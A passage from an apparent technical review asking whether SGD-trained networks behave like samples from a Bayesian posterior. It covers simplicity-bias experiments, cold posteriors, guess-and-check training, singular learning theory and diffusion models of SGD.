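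### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

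If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up constantly. The function in place $r$ of the ranking had a probability of about

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

so the most common one turned up in roughly 1% of draws. If the same law holds for functions far too rare to sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

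The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how well a standard compression scheme shortens the string of 128 bits. A string of all zeros shrinks to almost nothing, while a typical random string hardly shrinks. Every function with a high probability had low complexity, as a bound from algorithmic information theory had led them to expect:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

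Here $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network. The bound covers any sufficiently simple rule that sends many inputs to the same output, and the parameter-function map is such a rule. The bound only limits how common complex functions can be and doesn't prove that the map favours any functions, so the evidence for the bias comes from the counting.

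A second formula connects the bias to accuracy on new data. Suppose a learner draws functions from the posterior, given $m$ training examples that it fits perfectly. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, the average error $\varepsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

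With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and $\delta = 0.01$, a prior that treated all functions as equally likely would give $P(U) = 2^{-10000}$. The formula would then guarantee only an error below about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If simplicity bias raises $P(U)$ to $e^{-1000}$, or about one in $10^{434}$, the guarantee improves to 9.6%. A prior can therefore be very useful even if it gives the training data a very low probability.

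To apply the formula to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". This assumption is at least as strong as (b). Two of the three researchers later tested (b) directly in the study by Mingard and colleagues.

### Counting functions after training

With $P(f)$ as the prior of a function $f$, the posterior of a function that fits the training set $S$ is

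$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f' \text{ fits } S} P(f')},$$

and for any other function it is zero, so all the differences between the functions that fit come from the prior. The other quantity, $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, is the probability that training from a random start ends at $f$. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by brute force, training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks for each experiment. They stopped most runs after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and discarded runs that never got that far.

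Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a small test set. With 100 test images and two possible labels, $2^{100}$ functions, or about $10^{30}$, fit the training data.

Sampling random weights until they fit 10,000 images is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues estimated $P_B$ from Gaussian processes, the distributions over curves that Müller and colleagues also used. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process. Under squared-error loss, the posterior then has an exact formula, and drawing labellings from it takes little computation. Under cross-entropy loss, the posterior needs a further approximation, which makes the estimate less accurate.

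These are some of the setups in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, all with two possible answers:

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Average test error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit | fully connected, two layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 | 1.88% |
| Two groups of clothing photographs | convolutional, with max-pooling | 10,000 | 100 | 1.96% |
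| Positive or negative film review | recurrent (LSTM) | 45,000 | 50 | 4.28% |
| Radar data on the ionosphere | fully connected, three layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 | 4.59% |

The digits gave the cleanest comparison, with a million samples from each method. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For these functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average function had a probability of $10^{-30}$. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The posterior samples had an average error of 1.61%, slightly below SGD's.

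The *neural tangent kernel* predicted SGD less well than the Bayesian formula did, even though the kernel approximates gradient descent itself, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, while the formula involves no training. The functions found using the kernel made up only 65.8% of the SGD runs, even with ten times as many samples.

Adding max-pooling to the architecture, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most common one-error function on the clothing photographs, both under the posterior and after training. This is better evidence than a correlation within one setup, because the experimenters changed the prior and the results of training changed with it.

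The match between hundreds of functions is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its outputs on individual images. Suppose that networks misread one image in 30% of runs, another in 10%, and the rest never. Then 63% of runs get everything right, 27% misread only the first image, 7% only the second, and 3% both, so two error rates determine the probabilities of four functions. Likewise, the match across 913 functions mostly reflects agreement about how hard each of 100 images is, and two good but quite different learners would partly agree about that. The tangent kernel did worse, which suggests that shared image difficulty doesn't explain the whole match, but this is only one comparison.

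### Where the match weakens

SGD's results depend on batch size, which has no effect on a posterior. In an experiment on the digits with cross-entropy loss and Adam, Mingard and colleagues found an average error of 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the last figure to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. The optimiser also affected the results. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

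Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is accurate on the scale of $10^{30}$ functions. For practitioners, though, a change in batch size that more than doubles the error is large. Whether (b) is true therefore depends on how much precision is needed. It explains well why networks generalise at all, but is less good at predicting which of two training setups will generalise better.

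Their explanation for the match is informal. If one function fills a region of weight space billions of times larger than another's, far more random starting points should lead to it, even if SGD distorts the proportions by a factor of ten or a hundred. They compare this with the evolution of RNA, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often are also those that evolution tends to reach first. The argument doesn't require SGD to settle into a long-run distribution, so it avoids the objection that real training runs are far too short for that.

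It does require very large differences in volume, so the match should weaken when functions differ less in posterior probability. The match did weaken when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels for the digits. SGD found functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of SGD runs ended at functions that appeared in those samples. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the posterior. The match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

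The label-noise result is the study's strongest evidence against (b). In ordinary text, the same opening can continue in many ways, so a method that matches the posterior only when each input has a clear answer may not match it on text. However, random labels are an extreme kind of noise, and a network forced to fit all of them differs from a language model that learns probabilities.

The method has limits. All the tasks had two possible labels. The estimate of the posterior assumes infinitely wide layers, so the experiments compare SGD on a finite network with Bayesian learning on an infinite one. The infinite network, treated as a Gaussian process, also has no *feature learning*, which means its inner layers do not adapt to the data. The test sets cannot grow much, because doubling their size roughly squares the number of samples required. An experiment that needs a million trained networks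 for 100 test images would need about a trillion for 200.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

Testing whether simplicity is what makes networks generalise requires changing their preference for simple functions and observing the effect, because agreement between $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ is not enough by itself to show this. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) changes the preference in networks whose units apply the tanh function. Drawing the random weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias towards simple functions in these networks, but hardly affects it in the ReLU networks used in the earlier work.

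They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, using a ten-layer network, and compared weights of standard deviation 1 with weights of standard deviation 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with standard deviation 8 generalised much worse. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with standard deviation 1 usually learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both generalised badly.

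The second network was by no means indifferent to simplicity. Its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function. To see why that was too little, count the functions. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, the total probability at complexity $K$ is proportional to

$$2^K \cdot 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}.$$

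With $a = 1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. With $a = 0.9$, functions 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as likely. The network with narrow weights had a nearly flat distribution over complexity, as with $a = 1$. The one with wide weights strongly favoured complex functions, a bias that SGD did not correct.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied the average by the prior probability of that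 complexity. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that 1,000 trained networks found, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

They also excluded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising that limit past the target's complexity steadily worsened a learner that treated all allowed functions as equally likely. It hardly affected the network with narrow weights, which rarely learned complex functions even when they were allowed.

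This is the best evidence that the simplicity bias helps networks generalise. It does not fully separate the effect of the prior from that of SGD, because the width of the weight distribution sets both the prior and SGD's starting point. A training method that stayed close to its starting point would also keep the bias of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not rule out a contribution from SGD itself. Wider weights again made the networks generalise worse on digits and small colour photographs, but these systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation.

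### Posteriors that work better cold

Other experiments sampled the Bayesian posterior of finite networks directly to test whether it predicts as well as SGD does. If the posterior predicts much worse, SGD's solutions cannot follow the same distribution.

Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo sampling than the Gaussian-process comparisons had shown. In that work the exact posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, and *cold posteriors* did better than the exact one. To cool a posterior, raise it to the power $1/T$ with a temperature $T$ below 1, then rescale it. Suppose two functions have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At $T = 0.1$ they have 0.98 and 0.02. (Wenzel and colleagues cooled the prior along with the likelihood, whereas a tempered posterior in the narrower sense changes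 only the likelihood.)

Lowering the temperature of a Bayesian learner brings it closer to ordinary optimisation. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) treats gradient descent as the zero-temperature limit of samplers such as Langevin dynamics. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and on this view it is a group of samplers run without noise. In a toy example where the distribution had several peaks, the ensemble's members clustered at the peaks, while a single noisy sampler had trouble moving between them.

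If cold posteriors really predict better, SGD's departure from the posterior may be part of why it works. But the samplers used in 2020 relied on small batches and could have been inaccurate. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) instead used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which gives the weights momentum, moves them across the loss surface using gradients from the whole dataset, and then accepts or rejects the point they reach. This method is much more reliable, but it takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

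Their results largely contradicted the earlier conclusion. The exact posterior outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles on data like the training set, and cooling it helped little. They attributed most of the cold-posterior effect to *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image.

Some algebra shows how augmentation could produce the effect. Suppose a sampler sees $K$ versions of each of $N$ images, and averages the log-likelihood over the versions so that each image counts once. The resulting likelihood is

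$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y_n \mid x_{n,k}, w)^{1/K}.$$

The exponent $1/K$ would be right if the augmented versions of an image were exact duplicates, but if they were independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule would count each in full, and the exponent would make the likelihood too hot by a factor of $K$. Real crops and flips lie in between, so a sampler that uses this exponent at $T = 1$ gives the evidence too little weight. Some cooling corrects this, so a preference for cold posteriors in this case doesn't show that Bayes' rule fails.

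This removes one objection to (b) but doesn't establish (b). A posterior average can beat a single SGD run just because averaging helps almost any method, so the fairer comparison is with an average over many SGD runs. Izmailov and colleagues found that such averages, called deep ensembles, gave predictions distinct from those of the Hamiltonian sampler. They also found that the exact posterior generalised surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data, for instance through added noise. SGD and the posterior therefore seem to differ most clearly on unfamiliar inputs.

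### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct way to test whether SGD is special is to find weights without it. *Guess and check* repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only those that fit every training example. These are exact samples from the posterior used in (b), obtained without using a Gaussian process. If they generalise as well as the weights SGD finds, the architecture and the data must be enough to explain that generalisation.

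Experiments that guess random networks until one fits the training data use tiny training sets, because larger ones would take too many guesses. With two labels and no helpful bias, a random network fits 30 examples about once in a billion tries, and each further example halves the chance.

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly. They trained small networks on 11 examples with a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded failure on five test examples, and the networks fit the training examples while failing on the test examples. SGD with an ordinary loss does not end up at such solutions, either because it avoids them or because they are rare. To find out which, Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several methods that use no gradients, including guess and check, and observed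 that generalisation did not depend strongly on the method. They concluded that good solutions take up much more of weight space than bad ones, a view now known as the *volume hypothesis*.

Peleg and Hein (2024) disagreed. They pointed to confounding factors in the earlier experiments and found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, according to the summary in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). Chiang and colleagues had found that wider networks made guess and check generalise better, but Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped only gradient descent. If Peleg and Hein are right, the benefit of width comes from the way gradient descent searches, which (b) does not account for. They also found that greater depth made both methods generalise worse, but they treated that result with caution because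 it conflicts with much other evidence.

Alexander and colleagues studied the dispute in a setting where they could prove results. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from fewer measurements than it has entries. The network represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them.

They proved that as the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse until it is no better than drawing one set of weights at random and ignoring the data. The result holds when the function between layers is *anti-symmetric*, meaning that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's, as with tanh. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the entries of the matrix become independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some combinations of them gives no information about the unmeasured ones. But gradient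 descent recovers the matrix at any width in at least one such case, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to rank one. A deep network's prior therefore favours low rank. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the true matrix has rank one, the chance of guess and check failing shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check improved with depth and got worse with width, as the theorems predict.

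The width theorem is a counterexample to the idea that SGD always finds the same functions as sampling from the posterior would, but it is less clear how far it carries over to ordinary networks. The columns of the matrix correspond to the network's outputs on inputs that have nothing in common, which is why knowing one column gives no information about another. Images of the digit 3 are similar to each other, and an infinitely wide network can use that similarity, as the Gaussian processes on the digit data did. The theorem also leaves out ReLU, which isn't anti-symmetric. The experimenters tried to include it, but guess and check needed too many draws even for such small matrices. The known guarantee for gradient descent requires very small starting weights, so the difference comes partly from those starting weights.

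### A proof for random ReLU networks

By 2026 the volume hypothesis had firmer theoretical support in other settings. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those within fixed limits that fit the data to a given precision. Madhow and Wang call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it takes no account of simplicity. It amounts to guessing weights until some fit, which would take too long to run in practice.

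Suppose a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, and the learner uses a much larger one of width $W$ and depth $D$. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the learner's error rate on new examples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about nine million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 2 can explain the data, the numerator is 200,000. So the number of examples needed depends on the small explanation as well as on the large network, and can be far below the number of weights.

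The proof relies on fitting the small network inside the large one. Many of the large network's weights then have no effect on the output and can take almost any value, so the one small solution corresponds to a large volume of solutions in the large network. Earlier proofs of this kind, such as one by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), restricted each weight to a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the copy still works when every weight changes slightly.

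This doesn't contradict the result on wide matrices. The bound grows with the width $W$, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes uninformative once the network is wide enough. It also covers ReLU networks with a different distribution of weights. A version for corrupted labels is weaker. If an adversary alters a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels, the error bound in deep networks is of order $W\epsilon$. At a width of 1,000, altering one label in a thousand is enough to make this bound uninformative.

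The theorem shows that a posterior over weights can generalise well, as the volume hypothesis requires, but it also doesn't cover SGD. Claim (b) requires SGD to find the same functions as that posterior. Showing that both generalise well wouldn't establish this, because they could still make different mistakes.

### Why none of this reaches language models

None of these comparisons used a language model. The closest was the LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The experimenters removed the most common words from the reviews so that the same functions would recur often enough to count. Duffield and colleagues applied Bayesian methods to the Llama models, which are full-sized language models, to reduce forgetting when a model learns new material and to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their work leaves open whether ordinary training already approximates Bayesian learning.

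The amount of computation is only part of the difficulty. The posterior in (b) keeps only the functions that make no mistakes on the training set. That rule is no use for Bayesian learning about text, because a language model cannot predict every next token with certainty unless it memorises its corpus. A comparable test would need a likelihood based on the probabilities the model assigns, and a way to decide when two sets of probabilities are close enough to count as the same function. Even if the test compared only the top guesses, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 test positions would allow about $10^{470}$ functions, compared with $10^{30}$ for the digits.

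A smaller test would be to train thousands of tiny transformers on a corpus with known sources, sample the posterior of the same architecture by Monte Carlo, and compare how often each method produces models that memorise documents and models that infer their source. This would test the part of (b) that matters most for the contexts claim, which is whether SGD and the posterior are both biased against memorising. Simplicity bias might have this effect, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues themselves expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity, and a bias measured on 128-bit strings is very different from a bias towards modelling authors.

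## 2023 to 2026: extending the comparison to loss landscapes with flat directions

Comparing functions instead of weights avoids the problem of flat directions but does not solve it. Claim (a), that SGD's final weights look like draws from the posterior, still requires an account of the loss landscape, which in a large network is almost flat in most directions. Since 2023, several researchers have taken this account from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

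### Why different weights compute the same function

Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. This barely affects the quadratic derivation, because each swap produces a separate copy of the solution with its own bowl. Continuous changes that preserve the function are a bigger problem. For example, when two units have identical input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters, so one output weight can increase by any amount if the other decreases equally.

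A network may have one more unit than it needs. The spare unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, applies tanh, and multiplies the result by a second weight $v$. For small weights, it adds about $vwx$ to the output, and so about $v^2w^2$ to the loss. The loss is lowest wherever $v = 0$ or $w = 0$, so the minima form a cross when plotted with $v$ and $w$ as axes. The curvature is zero in one direction along each arm, and in both directions at the centre.

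A model is *singular* if different but nearby weights can give the same predictions, so that the curvature at the true solution may be zero in some directions. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) lists mixture models, low-rank matrix factorisations and neural networks as standard examples. The older formulas fail for all of them. A single zero curvature makes the Gaussian posterior infinitely wide in that direction, and it also makes the evidence infinite in Smith and Le's formula, which contains the logarithm of every curvature.

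### Measuring volume instead of curvature

Watanabe's theory works with volumes. Around a solution $w^*$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. The *multiplicity* $m$ makes a smaller correction.

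With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the distance is $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100 million, these distances are 0.0001 and 0.01. An ordinary quadratic bowl with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. Flatter solutions have a smaller $\lambda$, and a completely flat direction adds nothing to it. For the spare unit, $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere on the cross, and $m$ rises from 1 on the arms to 2 at the centre.

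The volume determines how much posterior probability a solution gets. With $n$ training examples, the posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L$ is the average loss. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The region around $w^*$ therefore contributes about $e^{-nL(w^*)}\,V(1/n)$, or $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times $n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this contribution is the *free energy*:

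$$F \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the posterior probability. In Watanabe's theory, the same coefficient $\lambda$ also determines a Bayesian's average excess loss on new data, which is about $\lambda/n$.

Calculating $\lambda$ exactly requires difficult geometry, but researchers can estimate it by sampling weights near the solution from a tempered posterior proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$, with $\beta = 1/\log n$. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss from the solution to the sampled weights. If the loss is bowl-shaped in all $d$ weights, the estimate is $d/2$, which is the correct value. It is smaller for flatter loss landscapes.

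### When the posterior switches solutions

Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 50$, while solution B has a slightly lower loss of 0.099 but $\lambda = 200$. B has the lower free energy when

$$0.001\,n > 150 \log n,$$

which is true above about 2.2 million examples.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,763 | A, by 1,072 nats |
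| 2,200,000 | 220,730 | 220,721 | B, by 9 nats |
| 3,000,000 | 300,746 | 299,983 | B, by 763 nats |

Within about 10,000 examples, less than half a percent of the total, the odds go from roughly 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B. This abrupt change is a *Bayesian phase transition*. Its exact position depends on terms that the formula leaves out and on which examples happen to be in the dataset. If the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the position varies by about 160,000 examples from one dataset to another.

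In the example, the posterior sometimes favours the solution that generalises worse, which complicates the common summary that Bayesian learning favours simple solutions that generalise well. At one million examples, adding $\lambda/n$ to each loss gives 0.10005 for A and 0.0992 for B, so B would predict new data better, yet nearly all the posterior is on A. From 150,000 examples to 2.2 million, the posterior favours A even though B would predict better. Lower $\lambda$ means better prediction only when comparing solutions with about the same loss.

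The example also involves no training. Its dataset grows, whereas SGD usually trains on a fixed dataset for more and more steps. Any link between posterior switches and events during training needs separate evidence.

### Jumps during training

The best-known attempt to find that link comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network is tiny. It takes in six numbers, only one of which is ever non-zero, squeezes them into two, and tries to reconstruct all six. Each input has an arrow in the plane that represents it, so the weights look like six arrows plus six biases. Certain regular arrangements are *critical points*, where the gradient of the loss is zero:

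| Arrangement | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with one input ignored | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the ignored input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon uses the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, all of which the first pentagon leaves free. Each of these three numbers adds 1/2 to $\lambda$.

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior by MCMC, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a success for the theory, since a formula for very large datasets might not have worked with a few hundred examples. Below 400 examples they could no longer classify the samples reliably.

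They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches matched the losses of the known critical points. At each drop, the estimated $\lambda$ jumped up. Chen and colleagues proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which says that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior has a corresponding switch between the same two solutions. Murfet, one of the researchers, argues that with enough data, the only real requirement for such a switch is that the later solution has the higher $\lambda$. If the later solution had both the lower loss and the lower $\lambda$, the posterior would favour it from the start, so no switch would occur.

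This is weak evidence for (a). Gradient descent slows down at critical points whether or not it is Bayesian, and many accounts of training that don't involve posteriors also predict a path from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. The hypothesis also works in only one direction, since the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in the SGD runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the jump is very unlikely at any given step. They also used atypical starting points: one set of runs began near a four-sided arrangement, to make high-loss plateaus easier to see, and another began at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. So SGD and the posterior have some regions in common in this network, but the experiment does not show that those regions occur equally often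 in both.

### SGD as slow diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker address frequencies directly, with a formula for the long-run distribution of SGD's weights. They start from how far the weights travel. A particle that takes independent random steps ends up at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. Late in training, a network's weights typically spread more slowly:

$$R(t) \propto t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}, \qquad d_{\text{walk}} > 2.$$

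If $d_{\text{walk}} = 4$, going ten times as far takes 10,000 times as many steps, instead of 100 times as many. Particles in porous rock behave this way because dead ends and narrow channels slow them down. In this analogy, the pores are the regions of low loss.

How slow the movement is depends on two quantities. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much low-loss volume surrounds a point. The *spectral dimension* $d_s$ describes how quickly SGD spreads through that volume, since the volume it has visited grows as $t^{d_s/2}$. A relation from the physics of porous media connects them:

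$$d_{\text{walk}} = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time taken to cover it. Crossing a distance $\xi$ takes a time of about $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$, so

$$D = \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}} = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

The length $\xi$ is the scale at which one averages over the fine detail of the landscape.

The last step concerns many runs at once. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of runs drifts downhill and spreads out. They give it a modified time derivative, so that the rate of change depends on the whole history of the process. This slows the approach to a steady state without altering the steady state. In a region where $D$ is roughly constant, the result is

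$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma L(w)}{D}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the downhill pull. For $N$ examples, the likelihood in Bayes' rule is $\exp(-NL(w))$. With $\gamma = 1$, SGD's distribution is therefore the likelihood raised to the power $1/(ND)$. Multiplied by a prior, it is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how freely SGD can move in that region. The prior is an addition, because the formula for SGD has none.

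Whether a region with higher $\lambda$ is hotter or colder depends on $\xi$. Suppose $d_s = 10$, and compare a region with $\lambda = 10$ to a more complex one with $\lambda = 15$. At $\xi = 2$, $D$ is 1 in the first region and 0.5 in the second, so the more complex region is colder. At $\xi = 0.5$, $D$ is 1 in the first region and 2 in the second, so the more complex region is hotter. The paper remarks that diffusion is faster where $\lambda$ is low, but this is true only for $\xi$ above 1, and the value of $\xi$ that best fits the paper's experiment is 0.5.

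### What the experiments test

To check the slow diffusion, Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training three small language models already trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and fine-tuned three image classifiers. They estimated $\lambda$ by sampling and fitted a power law to the distance the weights had moved. The last column below is calculated from the fitted exponent. Ordinary random steps would give an exponent of 0.5 and a value of 3.2 in that column.

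| Model | $\lambda$ | $d_s$ | Exponent | Distance after ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.1 times as far |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |
| VGG | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 1.002 times |

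The power law fits very well, with $r^2$ of 0.98 or higher. But we can learn little about $\lambda$ from the fit, because $d_s$ was calculated by multiplying the fitted exponent by $2\lambda$, and any power law would have produced some value of $d_s$. The theory's main prediction here, that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$, is therefore equivalent to the exponent never exceeding 0.5. The largest language model's exponent is close to 0.5, so its weights moved almost like an ordinary random walk. The runs were also short and started from already trained models, with 1,000 further steps for the language models and 2,000 steps of SGD for the classifiers.

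They tested the steady state directly on *two moons*, a standard toy problem in which a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, each from a different random start, and discarded the runs that did not converge. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of posterior samples, which they drew by Langevin dynamics. One cluster held a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior samples. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

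That number is impressive only if the comparison could easily have failed, and several choices made failure less likely. The researchers picked the value of $\xi$ that made the theoretical distribution best fit the SGD results. They also started the Langevin sampler at the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest $\lambda$ because, according to the theory, the posterior concentrates there. The sampler then took about 10,000 very small steps from each start, which may not be enough to leave the neighbourhood. The most damaging evidence against (a) would be regions that the posterior favours and SGD never reaches, but a posterior sample that begins at SGD's solutions cannot reveal them.

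The derivation also has a weak point, because it requires noise of equal strength in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that a small learning rate or a large batch makes this approximately true. Their proof shows that the difference between the actual noise and some perfectly even noise shrinks to zero, but this happens because all the noise shrinks to zero. If the noise is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, lowering the learning rate leaves the ratio at 100. The steady state depends on that ratio, so uneven noise remains a problem.

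The formula also applies only within a region where $D$ is constant, but the two-moons test compares clusters that may have different values of $\lambda$. A steady state may also not exist. In their conference abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to "vanilla SGD" and add "(if it exists)" after mentioning the steady state. They acknowledge that noise in the labels could keep the weights circulating indefinitely, as Chaudhari and Soatto had argued.

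The theory doesn't cover Adam, which matters because most language models are trained with Adam or a related optimizer. In tests on handwritten digits, $\lambda$ correlated strongly with how far the weights had moved under SGD but not under Adam. Averaged over many settings, networks trained with Adam had a much lower $\lambda$ than those trained with SGD (3.1 against 12.5) and lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%). This does not contradict Watanabe's theory, because their training losses may have differed, but it shows that $\lambda$ alone is a poor guide to test accuracy.

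The 2026 result gives a plausible form for the relationship between SGD and the posterior, and one small experiment is consistent with it. It extends the idea of a tempered posterior to loss landscapes with flat directions. How often SGD ends up in each region is still an open question.

### Moving along a flat valley

Even without a steady state, we can study which way the weights drift once the loss has reached its minimum. Larsson (2026) does this in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* for Langevin dynamics, where the noise is equally strong in every direction.

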